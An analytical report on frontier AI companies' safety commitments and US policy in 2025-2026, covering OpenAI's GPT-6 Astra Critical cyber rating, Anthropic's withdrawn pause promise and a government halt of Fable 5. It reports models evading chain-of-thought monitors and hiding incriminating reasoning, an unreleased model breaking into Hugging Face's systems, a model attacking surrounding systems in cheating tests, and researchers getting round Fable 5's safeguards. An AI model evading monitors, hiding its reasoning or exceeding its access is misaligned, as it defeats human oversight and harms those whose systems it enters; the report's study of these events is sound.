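The evidence on earlier pledges is patchy, and much of it concerns deadlines and publications, which outsiders can check. xAI published a framework, which eight other Seoul signatories did not, but finished it late. In February 2025 xAI (2025) released a draft that applied only to future models, and promised an updated version within three months, but the update took six. In the update, xAI (2025) described thresholds and measurements that the company "may utilize", which left open whether it would use them. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, before the update. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published the safety information that developers usually release with a new model, although xAI had promised at Seoul to be transparent about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

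Laws seem to have influenced xAI's documents more than its own deadline did. xAI (2025) wrote its next framework, dated 31 December 2025, to comply with California's statute, and by June 2026 xAI (2026) was following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither document shows whether the company tests its models more thoroughly than before.

Meta has done more than it had to. It published a safety report on its Muse Spark model alongside its new framework, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises similar reports for later models, including where Meta's tests fell short. Meta said Muse Spark lacked the autonomous abilities needed to escape human control, so the report tested the company's openness but not its willingness to hold back a dangerous product.

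### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

That willingness mattered more in 2026, when several models became good enough at hacking to worry their developers. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested it on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks of a kind that no model could complete a year earlier.

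Anthropic later released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. In both cases, it offered the dangerous abilities to a few users and a safer product to everyone else, an option between selling a model without restrictions and stopping work on it.

These releases show that a company will accept some loss of sales for safety. They are weaker evidence that if-then commitments work, because Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a different policy two months before Mythos Preview. It might have restricted the model whatever its policy was, or without one.

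The restriction also did not keep the ability rare for long. AISI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute thought such skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that builds a better general-purpose model may reach a cyber threshold without aiming for it.

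### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule for Critical models had its first test in August 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

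OpenAI first interrupted its work after an accident during a hacking test, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. On 7 August it determined that one of them, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI reported eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned training run was on hold and that many research jobs were waiting until they met stricter security rules. Some Astra training continued under those rules. Monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

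OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The rating rested on several tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests the ability to write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

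Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added automated monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later. In a test using requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the protections might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

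Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. The framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, but some continued. OpenAI could answer that the model only might have been Critical on that date, and that its new security rules, which it applied to each job before letting it resume, were the required standard. OpenAI delayed an important product and held back its largest training run at considerable cost, which is more than sceptics of voluntary commitments might have expected.

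OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that it had met it within four weeks, while a finished model awaited release. It had not announced a passing refusal rate in advance, so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% was good enough. Other filters back up the model's own refusals, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much gets past all the safeguards.

One of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. But in other tests, which tempted the models to cheat, Sol had tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never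 did. A model that misbehaves less often and hides it better may be safer overall, but its developer is less likely to notice if it isn't.

### What outside testers found

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, tested whether Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any of those rated Elite. This casts some doubt on whether Astra meets the first condition for Critical, which covers flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Two successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, though impressive, don't clearly amount to "many" either.

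The second condition has stronger support. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were told only to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, and they invented new techniques to do it. That is close to OpenAI's wording about new strategies against hardened targets. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

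The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A fault in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. No security team was watching, and one of Windows' standard protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

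AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results support the rating but don't show whether the release was safe. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections. When the results came out, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks.

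### Do companies move the thresholds?

People who want stricter rules complain that companies set thresholds when models are far from reaching them, then rewrite them as models get close. They can cite several examples from OpenAI. Under its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped this scale and asked for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its work, even though "medium" had been its limit for release. Fortune (2025) collected mixed reactions from experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories and the greater attention to models that might evade their safeguards.

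The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage policies and society-wide measures would address it better. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objected that a response by society could not cope with persuasion at the level OpenAI had once called Critical, and that such a framework is meant to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

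In August 2026, when Astra was close to release, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rating Astra by the 2025 definitions on 1 September.

Some critics want to stop companies from revising their commitments at all, and propose what they call retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what a sensible person would have written in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. That person would probably have said that developers should pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on remedies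 and developers have put them in place.

Comparing today's models with what people used to find alarming is a useful way to check whether a company has forgotten earlier concerns, but it is less convincing as a rule for when to pause. Anyone writing a hypothetical 2020 commitment today knows what has happened since and can choose conditions that models have already met. Safety researchers also disagree about remedies, so a pause that lasts until they agree might never end, whereas an ordinary if-then commitment specifies what would end it.

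Companies reply that they drew the early thresholds badly, before anyone knew how capable models would behave. Even specialists find this hard to predict. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When OpenAI published its 2025 thresholds, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the one for Critical cyber ability as sounding extremely high, but a model reached it within 17 months. Some revisions, such as Google's "tracked" levels and Meta's broader definition of a dangerous model, have also made the rules stricter, and a ban on all changes would have prevented these too.

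Stelling and colleagues accept that some revision is legitimate, but they object that several companies weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a record of each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

Astra doesn't fit the complaint neatly. OpenAI kept its threshold and announced that a model had crossed it, although a looser definition would have avoided the delay. But in 2025 it had not specified the other half of the commitment, the safeguards that a Critical model would need. A company that waits to specify safeguards until a model is nearly ready never has to move its threshold, because by then it knows which safeguards it can provide and can set the requirements accordingly.

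## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had outlined its next safeguards in advance, and it came to think it could not build them in time. In February 2026 it kept the protections it already had and withdrew its promise to pause if it couldn't provide the planned safeguards.

### The old promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model was going to reach a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop developing and deploying it.

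The policy delayed at least one release. In February 2025, according to a Bloomberg account retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to go on sale, rivals were preparing releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for almost a week of extra tests, which showed it was less capable than the staff had feared. If the model had reached the threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to weaken it or postpone it further.

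Anthropic had always left itself a way out. In the first version, as GovAI recounts, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The clause now covered ordinary competition with a less careful company, not just an emergency that might never arise. But it was in a footnote, and many people went on treating the promise as unconditional.

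The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company loosened several things before the rewrite, including the escape clause.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; a general argument that a model is far from the threshold replaces fixed tests and the sixfold buffer |
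| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Goals, reports and recommendations replace the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review |
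| 3.3 | May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons becomes the ability to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of automated AI research; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Version 2.2 took effect in the month that Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but the timing gave critics an example of a company lowering a standard just as the standard began to apply.

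### What replaced the promise

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, not even the developer's own chief executive or people backed by a leading state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights.

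Anthropic's own plan for such models is more modest. The company will pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report what it finds. It doesn't promise to show that the risk is low before continuing.

GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The change concerns future models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors fell short. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

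Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to speed up AI research dramatically. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but described this as mostly a clarification.

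Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the missing promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. The goals aren't hard commitments, though the company says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if those models add significant risk.

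Anthropic may also justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly by arguing that rivals' models already make the world dangerous. Its first policy had largely ruled out this argument. If Anthropic uses it, the company must explain how its rivals compare and what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board.

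Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic's leaders judge that the public report leaves out too much for a reader to assess the risk. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, then receive a nearly complete report and publish their comments. Since version 3.2, the trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic has also voluntarily allowed outside review when the policy didn't require it. For example, it let METR examine its argument about automated research, and METR found the argument inadequate.

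### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change a month later and led the rewrite. He was defending his own work when he explained the change, but he was unusually open about how the old policy had affected the company.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block weapons-related answers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. Many other teams then had to help. Engineers built the classifiers into the product and kept them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked, or made sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities, and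 a public goal with the leadership's backing got them to cooperate. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have resisted jailbreaks as well, although he isn't sure that it was worth all the effort.

The policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but also to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew attention from duller work that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protection against a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which Anthropic could probably have met without the limits.

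Karnofsky thinks the policy became harmful when Anthropic began preparing for the level after ASL-3, which staff generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the business so severely that it amounted to a pause. With no achievable target, staff lost the urgency that had helped them prepare for ASL-3.

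The threat of a pause also affected how Anthropic judged its models. Finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he expected the problem to grow. Any company that evaluates its own models has this conflict of interest, and it matters most when it's unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

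### Why pausing alone might not help

In the policy itself, Anthropic gave a different main reason, that the danger depends on what all developers do. If careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

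An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Two companies each decide whether to pause or proceed, and a higher number means a better result for that company.

| What happens | Value to a company that prefers a joint pause | Value to a company that prefers a race |
|---|---|---|
| It proceeds and the other pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Both pause | 2 | 1 |
| Both proceed | 1 | 2 |
| It pauses and the other proceeds | 0 | 0 |

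Suppose first that both companies prefer a joint pause. Each still does better by proceeding, whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the other proceeds. So both proceed and get 1, although both would get 2 if they paused together. Any penalty above 1 for proceeding makes pausing the better choice for each company. Both have good reason to accept such a penalty, because it leaves them better off.

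Now suppose the rival prefers a race to a mutual pause, perhaps because it expects to win or doesn't believe in the danger. In that case, a mutual promise no longer helps. If the rival proceeds, it gets 3 instead of 1 when the other company pauses, and 2 instead of 0 when the other company proceeds. To make the rival pause, the penalty for proceeding must exceed 2, and somebody has to impose it against the rival's wishes.

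Anthropic's old policy worked like a penalty that applied only to Anthropic, which would have lost trust by breaking its word. If that loss was worth more than 1, Anthropic would pause and get 0 while the rival proceeded and got 3. Karnofsky thinks the real situation is closer to the second case. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, though he declined to name them. He also doubts that a pause would move governments to act. With the evidence inconclusive, he expects a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

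The argument depends on assumptions built into the numbers. Pausing alone is the worst outcome only if Anthropic does some good by staying in the race, or if its own model is no more dangerous than its rivals'. A company that thought its next model might cause the catastrophe should pause regardless of what others did. The example also treats a pause as all or nothing, but a company several months ahead can wait a few weeks and still be in the lead. Rivals' preferences can also change, as Karnofsky acknowledges, for instance after an accident that makes the danger harder to deny.

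### The case against the change

A promise to pause is worth having only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic benefited from its promise, then withdrew it when its leaders thought that moment might be less than two years away. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Critics add that employees had described the promise as binding. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible.

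The escape clause is only a partial defence. It applied only if a particular rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic had said that it would then press the government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise without saying that any rival had done this. Karnofsky answers that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thinks people should judge a revision on its merits, since a company that can't change a bad commitment may end up doing things that don't improve safety.

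Karnofsky's evidence that companies are under pressure to find their models below the threshold also supports keeping the promise and having someone else make that judgement. He considers this premature because few organisations have the necessary expertise, and many potential reviewers have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them. Anthropic could also have made less demanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

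GovAI's verdict was mixed. The reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They preferred an open change to either, and valued the new information about internal models. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

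Williams and Freund worried less than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Karnofsky went further and doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra in August 2026 is some evidence against this, but OpenAI needed only weeks to produce safeguards it considered adequate. Anthropic faced a requirement that might have taken years to meet, and no company has yet stopped for close to that long.

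GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Two months later Meta dropped its own statement about stopping development, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's change was the cause. OpenAI has retained its promise to halt.

Anthropic's standing among people worried about AI has suffered more clearly. By late November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally.

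### Delays without a promise

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's delay in September followed an internal model's unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones until it could better detect and prevent misuse.

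The company used the time for the kind of work the old policy was meant to encourage. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training begins. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry, but it still gives some support to Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic had neglected ordinary security while it concentrated on protecting model weights.

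Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended a longer legal waiting period, of 60 to 90 days, in the same essay. Anthropic can use the model for security and alignment work as soon as it approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

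It is hard to tell how much these steps hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic had released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. The company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

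The November delay was much longer than the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did more to improve safeguards. It shows that Anthropic can slow down without a formal promise, and that Karnofsky was right to think a flexible policy need not mean carrying on regardless. The 2025 delay would end once Anthropic had answered the stated question of whether the model had reached a threshold. By contrast, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the 2026 delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An outsider can check whether training starts in January, but can't easily check whether Anthropic should have been satisfied.

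Earlier in November, METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that much of the increase came from AI's help. The old policy's highest threshold for AI research was also roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. Dropping the old promise spared Anthropic the question of whether this finding required it to pause, and the pressure to answer no that Karnofsky describes.

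In version 3.4 the threshold is still a doubling, but Anthropic measures it across AI capabilities as a whole and against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. METR's estimate covers a narrower set of tasks and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Even if Anthropic has crossed it, the new policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably safer.

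Sceptics think the voluntary steps fall well short of what the danger requires. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals, including the longer waiting period, would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the strong measures in the essay. If he is right, Anthropic has not acted on its own argument, because a company that believes it can't safely pause alone has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals pause too.

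Amodei wants such a law, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. In its old policy, Anthropic tried to answer the second question in advance by naming the abilities and safeguards that would decide the matter. The November delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the safeguards it needed took years instead of weeks. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

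## Why has US policy so rarely tied release to test results?

No federal law makes the release of an AI model depend on test results, although Amodei and others have asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Since 2023, attempts to write such a rule have ended in a reporting requirement, a veto or a voluntary scheme. In June 2026 the federal government forced a model off the market, but it used an export law, and nobody had set out in advance what would justify the step.

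### A duty to report, and a veto

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to require developers to give the government their test results. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A developer whose tests found dangerous capabilities had to report them but could still release the model. President Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

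California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained, but it didn't specify which test result would make a risk unreasonable. The developer would have decided, and the state's attorney general could have challenged the decision in court.

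Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it singled out models by cost and computing power, regardless of how they were used. He thought this might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. His point about small models is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but the bill used compute only to decide which developers had to test their models. The tests themselves would have assessed what the models could do.

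OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress from California had publicly opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Some supporters concluded that Newsom had given in to the industry. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but that doesn't show that lobbying decided the matter. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

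### Preemption without a federal rule

The next obstacle was preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Developers complain that fifty sets of state rules would be costly to follow, and a single national standard would solve this problem. But in 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state rules without setting a national standard. The budget bill that the House passed in May would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

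Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the agencies have to persuade a court or put pressure on states in other ways. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, but Congress has not passed one.

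This dispute makes it harder to pass any rule about testing. A state that passes one may face a federal lawsuit, and members of Congress who want a national rule must also agree on which state laws it would displace.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to reconsider its hands-off approach. In May 2026, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) described reports that Mythos had prompted officials to consider a mandatory review of models before release.

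The government already had a body that tested models. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. But CAISI needs developers' consent to test their models, has no permanent basis in law and cannot hold back a release.

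*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May the White House had a draft order ready and had invited top AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump had declined to sign because he was worried about stifling innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text. The main change was to cut the maximum time the government could have a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but the record does not establish that Trump shortened the period for that reason.

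Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then offer the government early access. The order includes a capability evaluation and a threshold, but it doesn't require any safeguard when a model crosses the threshold. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify. The benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons, Karnofsky's main example of a danger.

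Trump explicitly refused to require permission for releases. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials in Washington had been discussing an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) read this clause as rejecting that idea. The same commentary noted that the order still starts to build what a mandatory scheme would need, a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

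### The June 2026 halt

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence for its newest models. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limited only what officials could do under the section containing it, and Commerce acted under export law.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) together give most of the sequence.

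| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, about 5:20 p.m. | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model |
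| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a group of US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce had restricted only foreign nationals, but these included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality on short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

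Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the directive in a private letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied partly on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies, a power Commerce had apparently never used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questioned whether the law gave Commerce this authority. Commerce had published three opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

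A finding by Amazon about Fable 5's safeguards, rather than a capability evaluation, triggered the halt. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials about the model. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters.

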